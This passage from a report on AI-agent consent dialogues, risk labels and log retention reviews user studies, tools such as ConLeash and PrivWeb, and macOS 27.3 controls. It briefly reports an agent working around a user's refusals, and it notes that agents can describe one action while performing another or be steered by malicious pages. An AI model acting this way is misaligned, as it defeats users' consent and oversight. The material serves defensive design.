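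These are self-assessments, and the survey didn't ask anyone to explain a request. Its results also suggest some caution, since 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. But when asked later about their attention to permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because someone can care about permissions without reading every request, but they show how much such figures depend on the question asked.

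When a request arrives, 31.8% of respondents check which file it names and 25.2% focus on the command or title. A dialogue that puts the file and recipient at the end of a long line is badly designed for these readers.

Their reasons for agreeing or refusing match several of the six facts:

| What respondents considered | What they reported |
|---|---|
| Action | 98.1% were more likely to allow read-only access, and 69.2% were less likely to allow deletion |
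| Data | 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information |
| Reach | 81.3% were more likely to agree when the access had clear limits |
| Fit with the task | 67.3% were less likely to agree when the request didn't match what they had asked for |

The last row is a reason to add a short purpose to the dialogue, such as "to issue your ticket". The product should take the purpose from the user's request where it can, rather than from the agent, because an agent can usually produce a reason for an unnecessary action.

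One interview participant relied on backups and Git, which stores earlier versions of code, to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests should show whether the user can reverse an action and how. Approving "Move 12 files to the bin, where you can restore them" is a different decision from approving "Permanently delete 12 files", even if the agent describes both as cleaning up.

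When asked what they wanted, 57.9% of respondents chose lasting records of the agent's activity, 56.1% chose finer control over permissions or resources, and 45.8% chose a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. These preferences are useful to designers, but they don't show that people would understand the controls or read the records.

Developers also don't represent the public well. About 70% of the survey respondents had at least six years of professional experience in IT, and 14 of the 18 interviewees used AI assistants every day. They know what a command or a working directory is, and they often have version control and a test environment to limit the damage, which someone booking a holiday does not have. The participants were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the study may have attracted people with unusually strong views on permissions.

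The public also faces different decisions from developers. A developer can get code written without giving the agent any personal information, but an agent can't book a flight without a name and often a passport number, so its user has to decide exactly which information to give and to whom. The dialogue therefore has to specify the data and recipient more precisely than many coding tools do, for a reader who is likely to know less than a developer.

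### Lessons from phone permissions

The older research on phones did test comprehension. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed.

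Getting all three right is a demanding standard, so the other 97% may still have understood something. Even so, the result suggests that displaying a permission may not be enough to inform people about it.

In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions at installation, and a user who objected to one usually had to give up the app. Since Android 6, released in 2015, apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions, such as camera access, while running. Later versions let people allow access only while using an app, or only once, and began withdrawing permissions from apps they hadn't used for a long time. The 17% and 3% figures therefore apply to a design that Android has largely abandoned, and they shouldn't be used to estimate how well people understand current phone dialogues, let alone agent dialogues.

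Some lessons still apply. People can judge a request more easily when they can see what prompted it, so it is better to ask for the passport number on the passenger page than at the start of the run. "Only this time" is also a plain way to say how far a permission extends. And it is better to describe the consequence of an action than to name a technical category such as "network communication" or "execute tool".

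Other lessons carry over less well. Phones have a fairly small set of permissions, so a user can learn what microphone access means and apply that knowledge to the next app. An agent chooses its actions as it works, and it may use the same email tool to send different files to different people. A user who is asked to let the agent "use email" therefore learns very little about what it will send or to whom.

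### Choosing how far a yes reaches

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that ties permission to what a tool does on a particular occasion. ConLeash works with the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents use outside tools such as email and file search. Many products that use the protocol offer "Allow once" or "Always allow" for a whole tool. A user who chooses "Always allow" for a search of the sales folder may therefore also allow a search of every personal file on the computer.

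ConLeash sits between the agent and its tools, and handles each call as follows:

1. **It intercepts the call.** Suppose the agent wants to search the sales folder for a price.
2. **It describes the call as a boundary.** A language model labels where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does. Here, ordinary information goes from the sales folder to the agent, and the effect is reading.
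3. **It checks the boundary against the user's rules.** Fixed code allows a call that an existing permission covers and blocks one that the user has prohibited. If neither applies, ConLeash asks the user.
4. **The user picks a scope.** The options might cover this file, everything in its folder, or a larger part of the project.
5. **It saves the choice.** Later calls within that scope run without another request, and anything outside it leads to a new one.

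An existing permission covers a new call only if all four parts fit:

input ⊑ input′ and destination ⊑ destination′ and sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effect ⊑ effect′

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than", and the marks show which parts belong to the existing permission. For example, access to a single file is narrower than access to its folder, and read-only access is narrower than read and write access.

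Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read ordinary files in the sales folder. The agent can open another price list there without asking. Searching the user's home folder would fail the input test, and deleting the price list would fail the effect test. Emailing the list outside the company would fail both the destination and effect tests. A permission for the whole tool can't distinguish between these actions.

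Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language. In one example, a user forbids sending files from outside the project to external recipients. The agent later finds a sensitive file outside the project, compresses it, and tries to email the compressed copy. ConLeash blocks the email because the compressed copy inherits the original file's sensitivity label.

In a test on 50 recorded work sessions from six developers, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission. But its fixed code relies on labels from the language model, which are sometimes wrong. If the model labels a payroll file as ordinary, the user may see the wrong options or no request at all.

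ConLeash also supplies only some of the six facts. It covers the action, data, destination and scope, but can't express a time limit such as "allow for today". Its effect labels distinguish deleting from reading, but not moving a file to the bin from deleting it permanently.

Li and colleagues recruited 16 participants through university mailing lists and LinkedIn to see how people used ConLeash. Nine of them used AI agents daily. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual choice of "Allow", "Deny" or "Always allow".

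Participants gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual dialogue. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. On a five-point scale, the median rating for informed consent was 5 with ConLeash and 4 without it. The median rating for confidence about the scope of a permission was 5 with ConLeash and 3 without it.

None of these results shows that participants understood what they had allowed. The ratings measure how informed people felt, and the studies of review screens found that confidence can rise without a clear improvement in accuracy. Researchers could have tested comprehension by asking participants which actions the agent could later take without permission.

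The greater use of lasting permissions is also hard to interpret. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants had said they used "Always allow" simply to dismiss requests. They may have chosen ConLeash's scoped permissions because they understood the limits, or because these were a less worrying way to dismiss the dialogue. A narrow scope has the advantage of limiting the damage from a careless click, but choosing it doesn't show that participants understood what they were allowing.

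ConLeash may still avoid a difficulty that Yan's participants faced when they had to set standing rules before seeing any requests. With ConLeash, people see the specific file or recipient when they choose a scope, which should be easier. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so comparing them can't show whether it is.

### What a refusal covers

Users may also be unsure what a refusal covers. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

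When a user refuses a request, the agent should often look for another way to do the task. A user who refuses to send a passport number to a booking agency may be happy for the agent to book with the airline instead. But someone who refuses because they no longer want to travel would be annoyed if the agent kept trying. The dialogue could offer "Don't use this agency" and "Stop booking" as separate answers, and then confirm what the agent will do next.

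Refusal also has to be easy to find. In *The Privacy Placebo*, Guo and Wei (2026) examined consent banners on 500 websites for obstacles, including scrolling, delays and hidden controls, that visitors meet before they can choose anything other than acceptance. They recommend showing the alternatives together, keeping each explanation next to its action, and giving people a permanent way to change their minds. They measured the effort banners require, not what visitors understand, but an agent dialogue with a large "Allow" button and refusal hidden under "More options" would create the same kind of obstacle.

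### One email at three depths

Suppose Sam asks an agent to email the March sales figures to Priya Shah, an accountant at another firm. The agent finds a spreadsheet called march.xlsx, which contains the sales figures but also a sheet of staff salaries. A typical raw request might look like this:

```
send_email_with_attachment(
  to="p.shah@hartley.example",
  file="/home/sam/Finance/march.xlsx"
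)
[Allow]   [Always allow]
```

Sam may be able to pick out the recipient and file name, but the dialogue doesn't mention the salaries. If "Always allow" applies to the whole tool, it lets the agent send any file to anybody, though Sam might think it only covers emails to Priya.

However detailed the description in a consent dialogue is, the product should write it from the call the software is about to carry out, because an agent that is mistaken or influenced by an attacker can describe one action and perform another.

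**A single question**

> Email march.xlsx to Priya Shah?
>
> [Send once]   [Don't send]

Sam can read this in a couple of seconds, and "Send once" limits a mistake to one email. That would be enough for a harmless file that Sam sends to Priya every month. But the question doesn't show the salary sheet, and a familiar name could hide an old or incorrect address. Sam also has to remember that Priya works for another firm and that nobody can reliably recall a sent email.

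**A short summary**

> **Send staff salaries outside your company?**
>
> **To:** Priya Shah, Hartley Accounts (p.shah@hartley.example)
>
> **Attachment:** march.xlsx, containing sales, costs and staff salaries
>
> **After sending:** Priya can keep or forward the file, and you can't take it back.
>
> **Permission:** This email only
>
> [Send]   [Choose another file]   [Don't send]

This version contains all six facts and puts the unexpected one in the heading. It also lets Sam correct the mistake without cancelling the task. But it takes longer to read, and Sam would probably start skipping these summaries if every email produced one. A severity colour might draw attention to the salaries, but it couldn't replace the words.

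The summary also depends on how well the product can inspect the spreadsheet. If the product misses a hidden sheet, the neat list of contents will make Sam more confident in an incomplete description. If it can't open the file at all, it should show "Contents not checked" instead of listing only the file name.

**A summary with further detail**

The dialogue opens with the same summary but adds a "Review details" button. Behind it, Sam can read the full message, preview each sheet, see the exact call, and set a permission for later emails, for example:

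> Until Friday, allow files from Finance/Sales reports to go to p.shah@hartley.example without asking.

This lets a doubtful user check and gives an expert the technical details. It can also save Sam from answering the same question several times that week. However, Sam has more to read and a harder decision to make, because Sam has to think about files the agent hasn't chosen yet. If the folder were simply "Finance", the rule would also cover next month's salaries.

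Most people probably won't open the details, so nothing they need for the immediate decision should appear only there. The summary would be the best default for this email because the data is sensitive, the recipient is outside the company, and Sam can't undo the action. The single question would be enough for a sales report that Priya has received before. Nobody has compared these three versions, so a product team would have to test whether people like Sam notice the salaries.

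## Marking risk with labels, colours and icons

A product can also mark the step itself, for example with a coloured border, an icon or the words "high risk". Sam would take in a red border around the attachment faster than a sentence about salaries. But a mark gives less information than a sentence, and it works only if people know what it means.

### Three meanings of a red dot

A red dot beside the booking agent's window could mean that the agent is running, that the page contains a passport number, or that the agent is about to do something harmful, and the user would need to respond differently to each.

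| Indicator | What it marks | In the Lisbon booking | What the user might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | What the agent is doing or controlling now | "Agent controlling this tab" | Leave the mouse alone, or stop the agent |
| Sensitivity | The kind of data involved | "Passport number" | Check who will receive it |
| Predicted danger | How likely or serious the harm from an action is | "High risk: unrecognised company" | Refuse, or look more closely |

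The sensitivity of the data an action uses often doesn't match how dangerous the action is. Sending a passport number to the airline involves sensitive data, but the user can't fly without doing it. Adding the £24 insurance would charge the user for something they don't want, even though it involves no sensitive data. If the product marked both sensitive data and danger in red, the user would see red on every booking, usually for something harmless.

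Products can compute these marks in three ways. Fixed rules suit state indicators best, because the browser or operating system can detect which program is sending the clicks. Rules can also mark a field labelled "passport number" as sensitive, or every payment as risky. They produce the same result every time, so developers can test them thoroughly, but a rule that flags every payment will also flag the £187 fare the user asked for.

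Data classification sorts the text or images on a page into categories such as health or financial information. A classifier can recognise a passport number in an unlabelled box, but it can also misread one, and knowing the category isn't enough to decide whether a particular recipient should have the number.

A language model can consider more context than a written rule by rating the risk from the user's request, the page and the proposed action. It could flag the insurance as something the user never requested, even if nobody had written a rule about insurance. But, as with any model review, a malicious page can manipulate the answer. A score such as "87% risk" also looks like a measured frequency, but it is one only if about 87 of every 100 actions with that score turn out to be harmful, which a team would have to check.

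### When 85% of warnings are wrong

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. An indicator flags 90% of the harmful ones, which is 9 warnings. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless ones, which is another 49.5. The user sees about 59 warnings, and only 15% of them are right. The general formula is:

share of warnings that are right = h × s / (h × s + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of actions that are harmful, s is the share of harmful actions that the indicator flags, and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags. s is 90% throughout the table.

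| Harmful actions per 1,000 | Harmless actions flagged | Total warnings | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 59 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 14 | 64.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 51 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 6 | 15% |

At 60 steps per booking, 1,000 actions is about 17 bookings. At a false-flag rate of 5%, the user sees three or four warnings per booking, about three of them false. At 0.5%, the user sees less than one warning per booking on average, and most warnings are correct.

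The bottom two rows show what happens when the agent improves. The indicator is as good as before, but a larger share of its warnings are false because there are fewer harmful actions to find. A product team therefore has to measure the indicator again whenever it changes the agent.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the team picks the threshold above which a mark appears. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are harmful and the indicator flags 9 of them. For at least half its warnings to be right, it must flag no more than 0.9% of harmless actions. Reducing false flags to that level usually means missing more harmful actions. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false flags from 5% to 0.5% of harmless actions, but also reduces the number of harmful actions caught from 9 to 7. If users act on 30% of warnings when most are false and 70% when most are right, they stop 2.7 harmful actions at the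 lower threshold and 4.9 at the higher one. These response rates are invented, but they show how users can stop more harmful actions with an indicator that catches fewer of them.

That reasoning doesn't cover irreversible harm. One of the three unmarked actions might leak a passport number, so actions that could cause this kind of harm still need a fixed limit.

Adding more warning levels doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the team keeps the lower threshold but marks warnings above the higher one red and the rest amber. Red then covers 7 harmful actions and about 5 harmless ones. Amber covers 2 harmful actions and about 45 harmless ones, so only 4% of amber marks are on harmful actions. Users would soon learn to ignore amber, and might become less attentive to red as well. The team would do better to leave the amber marks off the live display and list them on the review screen.

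A separate risk level is worth showing only if users should respond to it differently. Teams also need evidence that the levels differ in practice. Testers would need to examine over 2,000 actions at each level to reliably distinguish a 1% rate of harmful actions from a 2% rate, and few teams could do that for a five-colour scale.

### PrivWeb's three colours and two responses

In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed and tested sensitivity marks for browser agents. They first interviewed 15 people in China who had experience with GUI agents. Fourteen were men, and 11 had a master's degree or a PhD.

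Even in this group, many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared. Some thought agents could collect company files stored on their laptops, which the researchers considered a mistake. Others guessed, without evidence, that developers trained models on their data or kept it on remote servers. The group worried most about screenshots, which capture whatever is on the screen.

They wanted control over important data without having to supervise every step. They disagreed about when the product should notify them. Some preferred to know before the run so that nothing would interrupt it. Others wanted a record afterwards, though one acknowledged that people would probably skip it.

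PrivWeb sits between the web page and the agent. Each time the agent requests the page, PrivWeb does the following:

1. **It extracts the text from the page's code.** This includes form fields and labels.
2. **It classifies the text.** A small language model on the user's own computer looks for 13 kinds of personal information.
3. **It assigns a level.** A fixed table turns each category into a level and a colour.
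4. **It removes the information from the agent's copy of the page.** The user sees a coloured box around the original for about three seconds, and a side panel lists what PrivWeb found.

| Level | Categories | Response |
|---|---|---|
| High (red) | Financial information, ID, online identity, email | The agent pauses until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny" |
| Medium (orange) | Name, address, phone number, demographic details, health information | PrivWeb withholds the data and the agent carries on |
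| Low (yellow) | Location, affiliation, time, educational records | The same as for medium |

PrivWeb therefore has three colours but only two responses, so it isn't clear what users should do differently when they see orange instead of yellow. The ranking is also debatable, because the agent stops for an email address but not for a medical condition. Educational records are in the lowest tier, yet participants in the later evaluation were extremely reluctant to share university transcripts. A fixed table also can't reflect who will receive the data, which often matters more than the data's category.

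The classifier averaged 75.4% accuracy on 2,189 pieces of sensitive information from 107 recorded sessions. In the four categories that should pause the agent, accuracy was 100% for financial information, 85.7% for email, 72.5% for ID and 71.1% for online identity. If accuracy means the share of items labelled correctly, the classifier mislabelled or missed more than a quarter of the ID items. The paper doesn't report how often it flagged harmless text, so we can't tell what share of PrivWeb's warnings would be right.

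PrivWeb also can't detect text in an embedded PDF or some kinds of graphics. Users can click on anything it misses to hide it from the agent, but Zhang and colleagues observed that they seldom did. To notice a missing mark, users have to pay constant attention, which marks are supposed to make unnecessary.

In the evaluation, fourteen people with an average age of 23 each did six tasks, two with each of three versions: full PrivWeb, a version with notifications but no control, and one with neither. They then rated each version on seven-point scales.

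- **Privacy.** Participants rated full PrivWeb higher than the version with neither feature for protecting unnecessary and personal information and for reducing concern. It also beat notifications alone on the two protection ratings.
- **Effort.** Five of the six workload ratings showed no significant difference. The exception was frustration, which was worse with notifications alone than with full PrivWeb.
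- **Overall use.** Ratings of perceived control, user experience and willingness to use showed no significant difference, though 13 of the 14 said they preferred PrivWeb.

A risk marker may only worry users if they can't act on it. "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all," one participant said of notifications that gave users no control.

The study found no clear difference in effort, but with 14 participants it could easily have missed a moderate one, so this is only weak evidence that PrivWeb adds no effort. More importantly, the researchers measured how protected participants felt, but didn't ask them what red or orange meant or which details the agent had received. The three versions differed in whether they showed marks or offered control, not in how many colours they used, so the study can't show whether three levels work better than one.

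Few published studies seem to have asked people what an agent's risk label means. The studies of YoloFS and ConLeash didn't. In interviews, PrivWeb's participants said that clear names such as "Tsinghua University personal transcript" and labels such as "low" or "medium" helped them decide, while web addresses and code didn't. This supports putting words beside the colour, but it relies on people's own accounts of what they understood.

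### Browser warnings, padlocks and camera lights

Browsers have warned users about risks for much longer, and there is data on what people did when they faced a real risk. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. For warnings about malware and phishing (the use of fake websites to steal information), users clicked through about a tenth in Firefox and about a quarter in Chrome. These low rates show that people don't ignore every warning.

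Users clicked through more of the warnings about a site's security certificate, which helps the browser confirm that it has reached the right site. The rate was 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Badly configured but harmless sites often trigger these warnings, so clicking through was often the right decision. Firefox also remembered a user's exception by default, whereas Chrome at the time showed the warning again on the next visit. Click-through rates, like the approval rates for agents, therefore depend on more than people's attention.

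Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to help people both understand the threat and avoid it. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the new design, which used simpler text, made the safe choice a prominent button and put the option to continue behind a further click. Nearly 30% more of all users stayed away from the site, but the researchers acknowledged that people still did not understand the warning well. An agent's red label could likewise make people refuse more often without helping them recognise which actions are dangerous. Browsers have since replaced the designs behind the 2013 figures, so those figures are a poor estimate of how people respond today.

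Experiments on habituation suggest that people stay more attentive to a repeated warning if its appearance changes. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's responses to warnings over five days. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days, but it fell less when the warnings changed in appearance. In a separate three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, people who saw varied designs also kept heeding the warnings more than people who saw only the standard design.

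An agent could vary the appearance of its warnings too, but this wouldn't make them more accurate. If 85% are false, keeping people attentive to all of them mainly takes up more of their time. Varying the appearance also conflicts with a colour code, which people can learn only if red always means the same thing.

Many people can misread a familiar icon, as they did the padlock in the browser's address bar. It meant only that the connection to the website was encrypted, so outsiders couldn't easily read or alter the traffic. *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research understood the precise meaning. Many people associated the padlock with a trustworthy site, although nearly all phishing sites displayed one too. In September 2023, Chrome replaced it with an icon of two sliders, which suggests settings and doesn't imply that a site is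 safe.

If an agent product used a green shield to mean "the agent is running in a sandbox", users could easily make the same mistake and read it as "this booking is correct". The words "Can't access your saved cards" would be less elegant but harder to misunderstand.

Lights for cameras and microphones are state indicators, and the main difficulty is getting people to notice them. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, found that 45% of participants noticed a laptop's webcam light while working on the computer, but only 5% noticed it while working on paper in front of the laptop. Considerably more noticed an on-screen symbol. Apple added coloured dots to the top of the iPhone's screen with iOS 14 in 2020, and Google added indicators to Android 12 in 2021. The colours aren't consistent between the two, since the iPhone uses orange for the microphone and green for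 the camera, while Android uses green for both.

If half of people sitting at a computer miss an indicator light, a user who has left the room won't notice a small "agent running" icon.

### macOS 27.3 and the blue pill

Apple has recently tried both a warning and a state indicator for software that controls a Mac. It announced that it would tighten the permissions on 2 October 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Apple says it's tightening macOS privacy controls*). The previous month, a journalist found that Meta's Muse app could read his messages, although he thought he had refused permission. Meta said that he must have granted it (Engadget, *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*).

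The changes arrived on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3. In macOS 27.2, one setting, "Device Control and Data Access", let an app send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, reports that Apple has split this setting in two. "Accessibility" is for assistive technology, such as software for people who can't use a mouse. "System & App Protection Override" is for apps that automate tasks by controlling other apps, which would include many GUI agents.

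A user can now let an agent control Mail but not Messages, or make it ask every time. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) notes that permissions users have already granted remain valid. An agent that received full control in October will keep it unless the user changes the permission.

Before granting the broadest access, the user has to confirm a list of what the app will be able to do. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the list from Apple's support page, including "View Hidden and Recently Deleted Photos" and "Browse As You on Websites". These items are much plainer than Apple's 2024 wording for screen recording, which described an app as asking to "bypass the system private window picker". Even a TidBITS writer didn't know what that meant (*Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly*,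 2024).

Plain descriptions can still mislead. In *macOS 27.3*, the German site ifun.de summarises the developer Wojciech Kulik's objection that the warnings mix what the permission grants with what an app might do by misusing it. For example, they mention personal files and banking websites, but the permission doesn't itself unlock protected files. Apps from Apple's own store get the same warning as others, although macOS restricts store apps more. Kulik has a point about precision, but the broader warning has some basis, since Tsai notes that an app could reach some of the data indirectly by controlling other apps.

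This predicted-danger label has the usual weakness of a fixed rule, because a small tool that moves windows around and an agent that reads email can trigger the same red warnings. Kulik counted nine clicks to grant the permission. That may prevent accidental approval, but people who install several such tools could learn to click through. Other developers would prefer narrower permissions to stronger warnings. *macOS 27.3*, a second ifun.de article, lists their suggestions, such as read-only access and permissions that expire.

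The state indicator is a blue, pill-shaped sign in the menu bar that appears when one app controls another through the new override. It can alert users to an agent working in the background, where they wouldn't otherwise see it. But early testers complained that it stayed on for ordinary tools and that they couldn't dismiss it. The commentator John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, expected it to make him "*miss* the indication" if an app misused its access.

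That criticism is sound for people like Gruber. An indicator that is always on can't help the user tell wanted control from unwanted control, even though it is never wrong. But most of the complaints come from developers and enthusiasts who run many automation tools. Someone with a single agent might see the pill only during a booking, and would have good reason to wonder why it appeared at midnight.

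Apple could make the indicator brighter when an app takes control of another for the first time and dimmer for familiar pairs. This would reduce the repetition but make misuse by a familiar app less visible. Neither Tsai nor Help Net Security mentions any user testing by Apple of the descriptions or the indicator, so it isn't clear how well people understand either. Apple was still testing macOS 27.3 in late November and could change the design before the public release, expected in December.

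### When no mark looks like a safe mark

If risky actions carry a label, people may assume that unlabelled actions are safe. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect with news headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than when no headlines carried warnings.

The assumption is sometimes reasonable. In the original example of 1,000 actions, the indicator leaves about 941 unmarked, and only one of those is harmful. An unmarked action is therefore about one-ninth as likely as the average action to cause harm, and the user is right to worry about it less.

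Risk indicators can mislead users when their misses aren't random. PrivWeb can't read embedded PDFs, so it would never mark a passport scan in one. An attacker can also look for actions that the indicator misses and use only those. In both cases, the absence of a mark is no evidence of safety, but the user has no way to know that.

One response is to mark safe actions too. In the headline research, adding a "verified" label to some true headlines removed the effect. But an agent would have to put a green tick on nearly every step, and people assume positive marks mean more than they do, as they did with the padlock. In the checking studies, users with a list of green ticks were also more confident when they missed an error.

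Google did the opposite in 2018, when Chrome dropped the word "Secure" from encrypted sites and began marking all unencrypted ones "Not secure". Marking only the danger suits encryption because the browser can determine whether a connection is encrypted. No product can determine as reliably whether an agent's next action is harmful, so showing only danger marks would imply that unmarked actions are known to be safe when they are not.

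A "Not checked" label is more honest where the product can detect what it failed to check, such as a PDF it couldn't open. It should appear only on steps where the missing check matters, or people will learn to ignore it. The product could also state what its marks cover, for example "Checks payments and passport details. Doesn't check whether this is the cheapest flight." Neither label helps with undetected gaps in the product's checks. Those require limits that apply to unmarked actions too, such as a £187 spending cap that would stop the insurance whether or not it had been flagged.

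## Deciding what to log, for how long and who can read it

Suppose the product had no such cap, and the user noticed the extra £24 on a bank statement three weeks after booking. By then, only the log could show whether the airline, the agent or the user had chosen the insurance. The same log may hold the user's passport number and part of somebody else's email, which make it worth stealing or demanding in court.

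### What 60 steps leave behind

A run can produce six kinds of record:

| Record | In the Lisbon booking | What it can settle | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Cheapest direct return, hand luggage only" | Whether an action went beyond the request | Travel plans, and anything else the user mentioned, such as a companion's illness |
| Actions | "Step 41: clicked Continue" | What the agent did, and when | Sites visited and text typed into forms |
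| Tool results | The text of the airline's page | What information the agent had | Everything on the page, relevant or not |
| Reasoning text | "No extras needed, continuing" | What reason the agent gave | Copies of private facts, and guesses about the user |
| Screenshots | The extras page with the box ticked | What the page looked like before the click | Anything visible, including other people's details |
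| Approvals | The payment request and the user's answer | Whether the user agreed, and to what | Purchases, recipients, and when the user was at the screen |

For the £24 dispute, the action record is almost useless, because "clicked Continue" doesn't mention insurance. A screenshot from just before the click would show the ticked box. The approval record would also help, but only if the product stores the wording the user saw. An entry such as "Approved at 14:32" doesn't show whether the payment request listed the insurance or just the £211 total.

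Reasoning text may not give the agent's real reasons, but an engineer can still use it to discover that a malicious page influenced the agent, if the agent repeated the page's instructions there. The text may also contain the passport number, so a product that deletes the number from the form's record can easily leave a copy in the reasoning text.

Screenshots usually expose the most. *MaskClaw* (2026) points out that they may contain private messages, account identifiers, medical records and financial tables unrelated to the task. *PriMobiBench* (2026) adds that modern models can infer sensitive facts from such images, so whoever holds the screenshots could build a profile of the user that goes well beyond the task.

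Some of what an agent logs is about other people. If the agent opens the user's inbox to find a booking code, a logged screenshot might include a subject line from the user's sister about her test results. She didn't use the agent or agree to its terms. She probably doesn't know the screenshot exists, so she can't ask anyone to delete it.

### Ninety-one cents per user per month

The amount of data in one run is simple to estimate. Assume that each of the 60 steps produces a 400 KB screenshot and 20 KB of text:

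60 × (400 KB + 20 KB) = 25.2 MB per task

A million users running 10 tasks a day each would then produce 252 TB a day. If the company keeps everything for 180 days, it eventually holds about 45 PB (45 million GB). At $0.02 per GB per month, storing that much costs about $907,000 a month.

These inputs are assumptions, and some of them matter a lot. The table changes one at a time:

| What the company stores for 180 days | Total | Monthly storage |
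|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and text, as above | 45.4 PB | $907,000 |
| Text only | 2.2 PB | $43,000 |
| Screenshots of 2 MB instead of 400 KB, plus text | 218 PB | $4.4 million |
| Screenshots and text for tasks of 12.3 steps | 9.3 PB | $186,000 |

The last row uses the average length of the 96 runs that Zhang, Hwang and Nam examined for HANSEL, and is probably closer to everyday use than a 60-step booking.

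Searching and retrieving logs adds to the cost of storing them. A searchable index of the text might be as large as the text and need faster disks. At an assumed $0.10 per GB, it would cost $216,000 a month, five times as much as storing the text. Cloud providers often charge for data that leaves their systems. At $0.05 per GB, retrieving 1% of the archive for an investigation would cost about $23,000, and moving all of it to another provider would cost $2.3 million.

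The number of files also affects the cost of logging. The agent takes 600 million screenshots a day, and at half a cent per 1,000 writes, saving each one separately would add $90,000 a month. Bundling each task's screenshots into one file would cut that to $1,500.

Still, the original $907,000 is only 91 cents per user per month, or about a third of a cent to store each task for six months. A company that charges for its agent could easily afford that, so cost alone won't stop it from keeping everything.

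After 180 days, the company would hold 108,000 screenshots of each user's activity. Someone who broke into one account's archive could see half a year of bookings, bills and messages. Dropping the screenshots saves 86 cents per user per month, but the main reason to drop them is that a breach would expose less.

Shortening retention also reduces storage cost more than it reduces potential harm. Keeping screenshots for seven days instead of 180 cuts their storage cost by 96%, but a thief still needs only one clear picture of a passport number to do harm.

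### Six months in one law, no longer than necessary in another

European law both requires and restricts logging. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems in their work.

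Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

A system must record logs throughout its lifetime, but the logs don't all have to be kept that long. A guide by the software vendor Flux Point Studios distinguishes the six-month minimum for keeping logs from the ten years that providers must keep a system's documentation. A team that confuses the two periods could keep logs of people's bookings for ten years.

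The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, restricts logging. Under its data minimisation and storage limitation rules, a company may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose, and may keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no general number of days, so the company has to justify its own retention period. The rules also protect people other than the user, such as the sister whose subject line appeared on screen.

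The two laws conflict less than they appear to. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, and the Act specifically mentions data protection. The Act also requires records of events, but the wording of Article 19 does not require a screenshot of every step. A company could therefore keep a structured list of events for six months and delete the screenshots much sooner. This is an interpretation of the text, not settled law, and the company would still have to show that its list made the system's behaviour traceable.

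Most of the agents in the examples so far fall outside the high-risk rules. Booking a flight, buying bin bags and emailing a sales report aren't among the listed purposes, and a person using an agent for private, non-professional reasons isn't a deployer under the Act. The six-month minimum doesn't apply to the Lisbon booking, but the GDPR applies to the company's records of it if the user is in the EU.

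The same software can become high-risk when somebody uses it for a different purpose. If a recruiter has a general browser agent rank job applicants, for example, that purpose is on the Act's high-risk list. A business that repurposes a system like this can also take on the provider's duties. The Act exempts some low-risk uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, unless the system profiles people. An agent that copies interview times into a calendar might therefore be exempt, but one that scores the candidates would not.

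### What OpenAI keeps

Retention periods can vary within one company, as they have at OpenAI. For ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn, OpenAI kept chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them. Deleting a chat also deleted its screenshots, but removing them from OpenAI's systems could take up to 90 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives 30 days as the usual period for deleted chats.

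ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, so passwords the user typed stayed out of the record. But it could still capture the same private details if it later opened an account page that displayed them.

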